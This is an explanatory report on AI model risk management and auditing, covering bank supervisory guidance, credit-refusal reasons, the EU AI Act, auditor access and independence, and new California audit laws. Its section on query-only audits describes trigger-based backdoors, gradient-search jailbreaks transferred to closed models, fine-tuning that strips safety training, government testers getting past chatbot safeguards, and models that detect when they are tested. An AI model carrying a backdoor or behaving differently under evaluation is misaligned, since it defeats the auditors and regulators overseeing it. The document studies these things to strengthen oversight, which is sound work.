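- Do the loans in the training data resemble the bank's current applicants?
- Do predictions move in the right direction, and by a plausible amount, when one input changes or several change together?
- How much better does the model predict than a simple scorecard?

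Most of the answers come from experiments on the model, so assessing conceptual soundness becomes another kind of testing. The comparison with a scorecard may be the most useful. If the learned model has an AUC of 0.79 and the scorecard 0.78, the bank has to decide whether a gain of 0.01 justifies using a formula nobody can review. Close agreement between the two only weakly supports either, because models built from the same loans miss whatever information those loans leave out.

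### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 text. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the three elements, along with effective challenge, the model inventory and the expectation that banks validate vendor models. It now says that examining a model's theoretical construction will not suit every model, and that interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical. For learned credit models, this change mostly recognises what validators already had to do.

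Other changes loosen the regime. The table compares both versions with the UK's supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024.

| | US, 2011 | US, 2026 | UK, SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Banks of any size, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets | Banks with permission to calculate capital with their own models |
| Validators | Generally people with no part in development or use | Rigour matters more than organisational structure | No part in development and no stake in approval |
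| Review | At least once a year | As often as the model and its use require | Depends on the model's risk tier |
| Generative AI | Predates it | Excluded | Covered if it fits the definition of a model |

The 2026 guidance also states that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. An examiner who finds that nobody checked a model's conceptual soundness therefore also has to show that the omission led to one of these outcomes.

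The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving", and left banks to choose suitable controls. This is partly sensible, since back-testing means little for a chatbot that drafts letters. Oddly, though, the guidance covers a neural network that scores a loan applicant but not a language model that summarises her bank statements for a loan officer, although an error in either could lead to the same refusal. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that the agencies plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including these excluded systems. The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance for examining credit scoring models.

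### The British and international versions

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in 2023. The principles apply to all types of model. The PRA expects each bank to name a senior manager accountable for model risk and to rank its models by importance and complexity. A model counts as riskier if its workings are hard to explain in non-technical terms, its output is hard to anticipate, or its results are hard to reproduce. The reproducibility criterion could capture variation between models trained with different random seeds, but only if the bank retrains the model to check.

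In October 2025, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) told risk officers from 21 firms its findings from reviewing their use of AI. According to *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), some firms' policies rated every AI model as at least medium in complexity, but their inventories listed AI models as low. Checks every six months might be too infrequent for models that recalibrate themselves, and small changes could add up to a large one that nobody had reviewed. The PRA suggested approving a fallback model in advance and, in extreme cases, having a kill switch.

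In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participating firms said that the traditional emphasis on understanding how a model maps inputs to outputs was untenable for increasingly complex AI. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the wider system can do. Banks would benefit from a lighter duty to understand their models, but they are probably right about how far large language models can be understood. Most participants saw no need yet for detailed rules specific to AI.

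In May 2026, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) published a non-binding toolkit for supervising AI in capital markets, covering systems from older machine learning to AI agents. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in Capital Markets* (2026) lists the toolkit's four areas of focus as governance and risk management, outside suppliers, disclosure, and record-keeping and reporting. The toolkit gives supervisors sample questions to ask firms and suggests indicators to track.

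IOSCO's *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026) also reports that IOSCO members gather information mostly through inspections, regular reports and meetings with firms. Only a few reported monitoring markets in real time, and most respondents don't use AI in their own monitoring. A supervisor who relies on these methods learns a lot about how a firm manages its models but may never see a model run.

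### Reasons for refusing credit

American law gives people who are refused credit a right to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the official commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

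The commentary describes a way of finding the reasons from a scorecard. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed:

| Factor | Applicant | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limit in use | 15 | 50 | 35 |
| Missed payments | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Time at current address | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Income | 70 | 65 | None |

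The main reasons are card use and missed payments. The method works because the points add up. In a learned model, the effect of card use may depend on income and every other input, so there are no fixed points to compare. Lenders can use attribution methods such as SHAP to produce substitutes for those points.

Cickovic and Serafino (2026) argue in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, that these methods rely on assumptions about the data that rarely hold. The PRA's slides show results from their research, in which four attribution methods ranked the inputs of four kinds of model on data for which the true order of importance was known. Every method's top ten included eight or nine of the ten most important inputs for the linear model, but only four for the neural network. The PRA blames correlation between inputs and concludes that such methods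 are likely to mislead people about how a model behaves.

The slides may not support such a strong conclusion. All four methods picked the same ten inputs for the neural network, which suggests that it did rely on them. When two inputs are correlated, a network can use either, so an explanation can describe the model accurately but still be wrong about what affects the real outcome. Regulation B concerns the factors the lender scored, so this error would matter less than it seems.

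The order of the ten is a worse problem. Only one input was in the top four under every method, so a lender that gave four reasons could send quite different letters depending on its software. (These rankings describe each model as a whole, and the methods might agree more or less about a particular applicant.)

Attribution can therefore suggest reasons, but the lender still has to check them. In a 2022 circular, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau noted that such explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. If the letter gives high card use as a reason, the lender can lower that figure from 90% to 30% and run the application again. It should lower the applicant's card debt to match. Otherwise the inputs could describe an impossible applicant, such as one with no debt and a nearly exhausted limit, and the model's output would mean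 little. A lender that wants exact reasons can instead restrict the model so that each input's contribution adds to the others, but it then loses any accuracy that came from interactions between inputs.

European law points towards the same kind of check. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that giving the customer a complex formula would not explain the decision, but that describing how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

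Accurate reasons for a decision don't show that the model is fair. Cickovic and Serafino give the example of the Apple Card. In 2019, women appeared to get lower credit limits than similar men, although gender was not an input. New York's financial regulator later found no unlawful discrimination but criticised the lack of transparency. A letter that accurately gave income and card use as the reasons for a woman's limit would not have shown her how the model treated women overall.

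### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, treats two groups of systems as high-risk. One consists of listed uses that can seriously affect people's lives, such as scoring credit, sorting job applications and marking exams. The other consists of safety components in products that already need outside assessment, such as lifts. (Aviation is handled through its own legislation.) The company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, called the provider, has to meet these requirements:

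| Subject | What the provider has to do | In a credit model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, reduce them, and test against measures and thresholds set in advance | Decide how many good borrowers the model may wrongly reject, then measure it |
| Data | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors; look for bias | Check whether recent migrants, who have short credit records, are in the data |
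| Documentation | Record the design choices, what the system optimises for, the training methods and signed test reports | Explain why default within a year was the target |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Let a loan officer reverse a refusal |
| Accuracy and robustness | Reach an "appropriate" level, declare it in the instructions, and resist errors and attacks | State the AUC and the population it came from |

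These subjects cover much of the evidence an assurance case needs. The documentation rule covers the loss function, because the provider has to state what the system optimises for, but it doesn't require the provider to show how close training came to the optimum. The Act also gives no number for "appropriate" accuracy, so the provider chooses the threshold its own system must meet.

Harmonised standards are supposed to narrow this freedom. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025. At that point the bodies aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

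Even finished standards may settle less than providers hope. One standard for accuracy has to serve credit scoring, exam marking and face recognition, so it can hardly set a single error rate. It is more likely to describe how to choose a measure, collect test data and justify a threshold. That would still help, because it would make different lenders' figures comparable.

The delay to the standards was a major argument for postponing the high-risk requirements. A 2026 amendment moved their start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products.

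### Who assesses conformity

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider needs a conformity assessment. For some systems this involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring, job applications, exams and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
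| Safety components in regulated products | Usually a notified body, under the product's own legislation |

A provider that assesses itself must verify that its quality management system meets the Act, check its technical documentation against the requirements, and verify that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark, with no requirement that an outsider see the system first.

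A notified body audits the quality system and the documentation, and it can see the training and test data where it needs them. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it has to run its own. It can ask for the model's parameters only after other reasonable means have failed.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider described in advance don't count as substantial, which is similar to the FDA's change control plans. A lender that retrained its model with another seed would have to decide for itself whether the result was a substantial modification.

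Once a system is on the market, national authorities can demand its file and data, investigate it, and order it withdrawn. For credit models used by banks, the financial supervisor normally has this role, and banks meet much of the quality management duty by following existing banking rules. The same examiners may therefore use one set of records to check compliance with both the banking rules and the AI law.

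### General-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Their developers must keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the models, with exceptions for some open models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

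A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives more detail, and developers can use it to show compliance until standards exist. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories have to examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. They send the Commission's AI Office a report that explains, as a safety case does, why the remaining risk is acceptable. They also normally have to involve independent evaluators, unless they can't find suitable ones or can show that the model is at least as safe as one already assessed.

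Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can ask for access through an interface or to the source code. The form of access could decide what an evaluation finds, since in Marks and colleagues' exercise the only team that failed to find the planted objective was the one limited to prompts. A developer that refuses access or breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

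The Commission used its milder power first, sending requests for information in late August 2026. A request is not a finding that anyone has broken the rules, and the answers are still the developer's own account of its model. The requests matter mainly because a poor answer gives the Commission grounds to test the model.

### Checking paper and checking models

Critics of these regimes say that they check documents and procedures more than models. This is true of the checks made before sale on most high-risk systems in Europe. A lender with a complete file could still be using a bad model, just as the wheel firm could. Similarly, the PRA's reviewers caught inventories that contradicted policies, which is a real failing, but correcting an entry from "low" to "medium" doesn't change the model's predictions.

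Defenders reply that a supervisor can enforce procedure across thousands of systems. Suppose an authority is responsible for 5,000 systems, a tenth of them have a serious fault, and it has the staff to test 50 a year. If it chooses at random, it will test about five faulty ones. If it uses the systems' records to choose from a group in which 30% are faulty, it will test about fifteen. This is a good argument for keeping records, but only if the authority also does some testing. An authority that reads the records of all 5,000 systems and tests none may find very few of the 500 faulty ones.

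Like checks on procedure, some numerical tests can be applied at scale. Banks that use their own models to calculate capital for trading losses have long had to pass one. The model estimates a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, and the bank counts how often it does so in 250 days. Under the international Basel rules, a count of up to four puts the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone. The capital requirement rises as the count gets worse. The test is crude because, if the days are independent, a correct model has an 11% chance of leaving the green zone, and a model whose estimate is exceeded on two days in a hundred has a 44% chance of staying in it. But the test takes almost no staff, works for any model however opaque, and doesn't depend on how well the bank documents its model.

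It works because the outcome is known every day. A credit model's outcomes take a year, and the lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It has little reason of its own to find out, because a bad loan costs it money while a wrongly refused customer costs it only the profit on one loan. Supervisors could find out for some of these applicants by having large lenders approve a small random sample of those just below the threshold and report how many repay. If 1,000 such applicants default no more often than those just above it, the supervisor would know, without inspecting the model or the file, that the threshold is in the wrong place or the model can't tell the two groups apart.

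## Who checks, and how much they may see

An outside assessor can check only as much as the developer or the law allows. When Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) wrote *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, outsiders who tested the leading models could do little more than send prompts and read the replies. By November 2026, OpenAI had agreed to give four organisations access to checkpoints, training data and its own researchers. OpenAI chose the four organisations itself, which may matter as much as what they can access.

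### Five levels of access

Casper and colleagues call query-only access "black-box" and full access to the parameters "white-box". They use "outside-the-box" for information about how the developer built the model and how people use it. The table divides these levels a little further, and each row includes the access in the rows above it.

| Access | What an assessor can check | What stays out of reach |
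|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Error rates on new cases; whether changing one input changes the answer | Whether the test cases were in the training data |
| Output probabilities | Whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy; how likely a particular rare reply is | What happens between input and output |
| Weights and activations | Proofs for small networks; what internal representations do; which abilities return after further training | How far training fell short of the lowest loss; whether the labels are right |
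| Training data, code and records | The optimality gap; overlap between training and test data; the spread between seeds, if someone pays for the retraining | Whether the records leave anything out |
| Staff | Why the developers made a choice; which attempts they never logged | Whether the staff are candid |

Output probabilities are more useful than they look. Suppose a harmful reply consists of five tokens, and the model gives each one a probability of 0.1 after the tokens before it. The model will write that reply about once in 100,000 attempts. An assessor who can only read replies would need about 100,000 of them, on average, to see it once. An assessor who can see the probabilities multiplies five numbers. (This covers only one wording, and a harmful answer may have thousands.)

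The developer's staff can save an assessor a lot of time. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model usually takes code and settings that the developer refined over weeks or months, which an assessor without that help would have to work out from scratch. Cryptographic proofs can replace some access, but only for claims that someone has already reduced to a calculation, such as a score on a test.

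### The argument against query-only audits

Casper and colleagues point out that a model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so a tester has to guess which ones matter. Such guesses tend to miss backdoors, which are behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. A tester with access to gradients can search for failures by calculating which change to the input would do the most harm. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on an open model and trying the results on the closed ones.

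Testers who can only query a system also can't assess its parts separately. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to 1% of dangerous requests, and a filter blocks 99% of those replies. The tester sees one harmful reply per 10,000 dangerous requests and can't tell how much of that safety comes from the model and how much from the filter. If a thief copies the model without the filter, the rate will be a hundred times higher. Further training can raise it more, because a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a language model's safety training. An assessor who can't fine-tune the model can't measure how much harmful behavior such training would restore.

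Another of the paper's examples is less convincing. An auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. If a classifier can't detect the user's politics from the model's activations, that is stronger evidence of even-handedness than any number of sample conversations. But a good language model will nearly always represent something the user has just said, so the test will rarely provide this evidence. Even when the classifier fails, it may simply be too weak to find information that is there.

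*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends query access as the necessary minimum because it shows how a system really behaves, works for any kind of model, and carries less risk than stronger access. Google made a stronger claim in 2021, telling EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code.

Queries are enough to refute some claims about a model, such as the claim that its safeguards cannot fail, without access to its parameters. MeriTalk reports in *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026. In less than 12 hours per platform, they got past the safeguards of all four and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. The GAO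 agreed that it had run too few trials to compare the platforms.

More access doesn't guarantee a better audit either. In the AuditBench experiments, tools that read activations helped little with the hardest models. Three of Casper's co-authors also worked at Apollo Research, which carries out audits and benefits if developers grant more access. The main argument still holds for claims that a model will never do something, because a query-only audit can disprove such a claim but offers weak support for it, particularly if the model can detect that it is being tested.

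### Letting auditors in without letting secrets out

Developers object that an auditor could leak the model or the methods behind it. A leak could expose the company's trade secrets, and it could harm the public if the model is dangerous. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection.

One technical safeguard is an interface that runs the assessor's programs on the developer's servers and returns the results without letting the assessor copy the parameters. Designing one is hard because the assessor can sometimes work out the parameters from the results. If a layer takes 5,000 inputs, an assessor who sees its weighted sums for 5,000 suitably different sets of inputs can solve for every weight in it. The interface therefore has to restrict some requests, and someone has to settle disputes about which ones. Alternatively, the assessor can write tests using a mock model and mock data,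 and the developer can run them on the real ones, but the assessor has to trust the developer to run them properly.

The physical protection is a secure room at the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities in person. Working on site gives the assessor more freedom than an interface does, but it may let the developer see which tests the assessor runs and prepare the next checkpoint for those tests.

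The legal protections are confidentiality agreements and penalties, as in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues point out that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. This seems a strong reply to the objection about trade secrets, but a weaker one to concerns about theft by a government or criminal group, because each additional person with access is another target.

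### Who pays, who chooses and who reads the report

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how complicated an investigator's independence can be. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 of free computing credits, which METR spent on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. If models in that family tend to overlook the same things, the investigation could have a blind spot that more money would not fix.

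METR is a nonprofit, and having to pay a bill of that size might have stopped the work. But an auditor that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to preserve that goodwill. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, CalMatters reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

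Evidence from other industries suggests that who pays for an assessment can affect its findings. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie studied bond ratings from the 1970s in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012). Until 1974, the rating agency Moody's charged the companies that issued the bonds, while Standard & Poor's charged investors and gave lower ratings to the same bonds. Standard & Poor's then began to charge issuers too, and its ratings rose to match those of Moody's, mainly for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those with higher expected fees.

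Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally choose and pay the firms that audit their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment that tested a remedy. Some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories also cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much the change in payment alone contributed.

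Financial auditing provides some evidence on the other side. Mark DeFond and colleagues (2002) found no significant link between earning large consulting fees from a client and being less willing to warn that it might go out of business. They suggested that the risk of lawsuits and a damaged reputation keeps auditors honest. AI auditors face less of this pressure so far, because few courts or customers have had occasion to hold one responsible for a bad report.

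Control over the report may matter as much as the fee. Suppose a model has a serious fault, and each of three auditors would independently find it 70% of the time. If the developer hires all three and may suppress any report, there is a 66% chance that at least one auditor misses the fault and the developer can publish only a clean report. If all three reports go to a regulator, the fault goes unreported only if all three auditors miss it, and the chance of that is under 3%.

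The Federation of American Scientists argues in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors that companies select. This slightly overstates the case, given the GAO's covert tests, but it describes most audits. The proposed clearinghouse would handle auditors' accreditation and funding, which would give clients less power over them.

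### New laws in California and Illinois

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors. The first, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to set up a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on the register may sell or conduct covered AI audits. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor and refer the case to the Attorney General.

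The law doesn't require any developer to have an audit, as a law firm explains on Mondaq. It covers only audits that assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so it might not cover METR's tests of what a model can do. An earlier draft of the companion bill also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to a California Assembly analysis.

An auditor may not take on an audit if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it may not evaluate its own earlier work. Its staff may not negotiate for employment with the client during the audit. Earlier drafts extended this ban for 12 months after the audit, but the final digest doesn't mention an extension. Each report must describe the audit's scope, results and limitations, and the remedies for any faults. The description of limitations would be a good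 place to state the auditor's level of access, which Casper and colleagues consider essential for interpreting any audit.

The second law, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), creates a voluntary higher tier. The agency will designate "independent verification organisations" that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing the measures and methods for doing so. Each must report annually to the agency and the legislature, and according to Mondaq, the report must cover funding sources relevant to independence.

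A developer has one clear incentive to use these auditors. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that the company had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The meaning of this phrase is uncertain. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. A lenient audit that helps a company in court would be an example.

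Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought parts of the timetable forward. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the agency to publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and to start on the register by 1 December 2027. It also requests advice on placing verifiers inside large developers' laboratories.

The resulting report goes well beyond the September laws. It recommends compulsory independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Verifiers would need a licence and "sufficient" access to the models, and would have to give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News in *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters reports that the panel also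 wants the state to consider assigning evaluations to auditors, which resembles part of the Gujarat remedy.

None of this is binding yet. On 23 November, Newsom said that his administration had drafted the legislation and asked lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*).

Unlike California's September laws, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

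### Promises from the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI laboratories and committed his company to this. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

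The accord leaves a lot to the companies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in it and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but a company that wanted an easy audit would prefer that nobody check the auditors.

OpenAI has since put part of its promise into practice. In November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the evaluation, the four organizations can see checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and documentation, and can talk to the researchers responsible. This includes something from nearly every row of the access table. OpenAI linked the work to its commitments under the accord.

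Besides Apollo's tests for subversion, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training to help with debugging. It will publish what it finds, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

Goodfire's role may be the most useful of the four for improving a model, but also the least independent. If it later assessed a model it had helped repair, it would be checking its own work, which AB 1405 forbids in covered audits. The agreements are only a first phase, and OpenAI promises reports and longer placements. The first report that embarrasses the company will test the arrangement better than the list of what assessors may see.

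### What a certificate attests

Most companies that buy or sell AI will never have METR assess their systems, but they can buy an assessment from a certification firm. The British Standards Institution (BSI) announced three AI assurance schemes on 14 October 2026, which Biometric Update describes in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

| Scheme | What BSI examines | What a good result doesn't establish |
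|---|---|---|
| High-risk biometric systems | Technical documents, the quality management system and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and data | Legal conformity, until BSI becomes a notified body under the EU's AI Act |
| Language model applications | Correctness, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and quality of summaries | How the application will answer after its supplier updates the model |
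| Product risk management | How well the firm identifies, controls and manages one product's risks | That the product is accurate |

The language model scheme comes closest to the sample testing that a buyer needs. BSI tests the finished application, including the customer's data, prompts and filters, so the result reflects the system people will use. The result's value still depends on how closely the test questions resemble the ones users will ask.

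The risk management scheme leads to a certificate and a "Mark of Trust". It draws on a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and an international standard, ISO/IEC 23894. Like other process evidence, the certificate wouldn't show whether the wheel firm's network detects chalk. BSI also offers certification to ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI and gives even less evidence about any particular model.

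BSI cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them. The survey is evidence of demand for validation, but it does not measure whether assessors find faults. A better measure would be how often assessors find faults planted in test models.

### Enough assessors, and something to assess against

DEKRA, SGS and several TÜV companies offer similar services, so enough firms are willing to do the work. Whether there are enough qualified people depends on the kind of audit. Suppose ten frontier developers each release four models a year, and each assessment takes five people six weeks. That work would take 1,200 person-weeks, or about 26 full-time specialists. Having two people spend four weeks on each of 5,000 ordinary high-risk systems would take about 870 specialists.

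For frontier models, the number of assessors is a smaller problem than finding ones who can interpret activations or training runs and don't hope to work for the company they are checking. AB 1405 exempts accountants in good standing from some of its independence rules. Accountants have long experience of such rules, but that experience won't help them recognise a backdoor. For ordinary systems, cost is a larger obstacle. According to a 2025 California Assembly analysis, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, told lawmakers that audits were expensive and the field was still developing.

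Audit standards are further behind than staffing. Casper and colleagues found no widely adopted norms for AI audits in January 2024, and the EU's harmonised standards are late. Under California's existing frontier AI law, large developers write and publish their own safety frameworks. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its framework, but one that committed to little will pass easily.

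Under the November recommendations, the state would set the baseline and licensed verifiers would turn it into test procedures. This would stop developers from setting their own pass mark. But if developers could still choose their verifier, the one with the most lenient procedures might win the most business. The state would then need to assign the verifiers, or at least retest some of the models they had passed.
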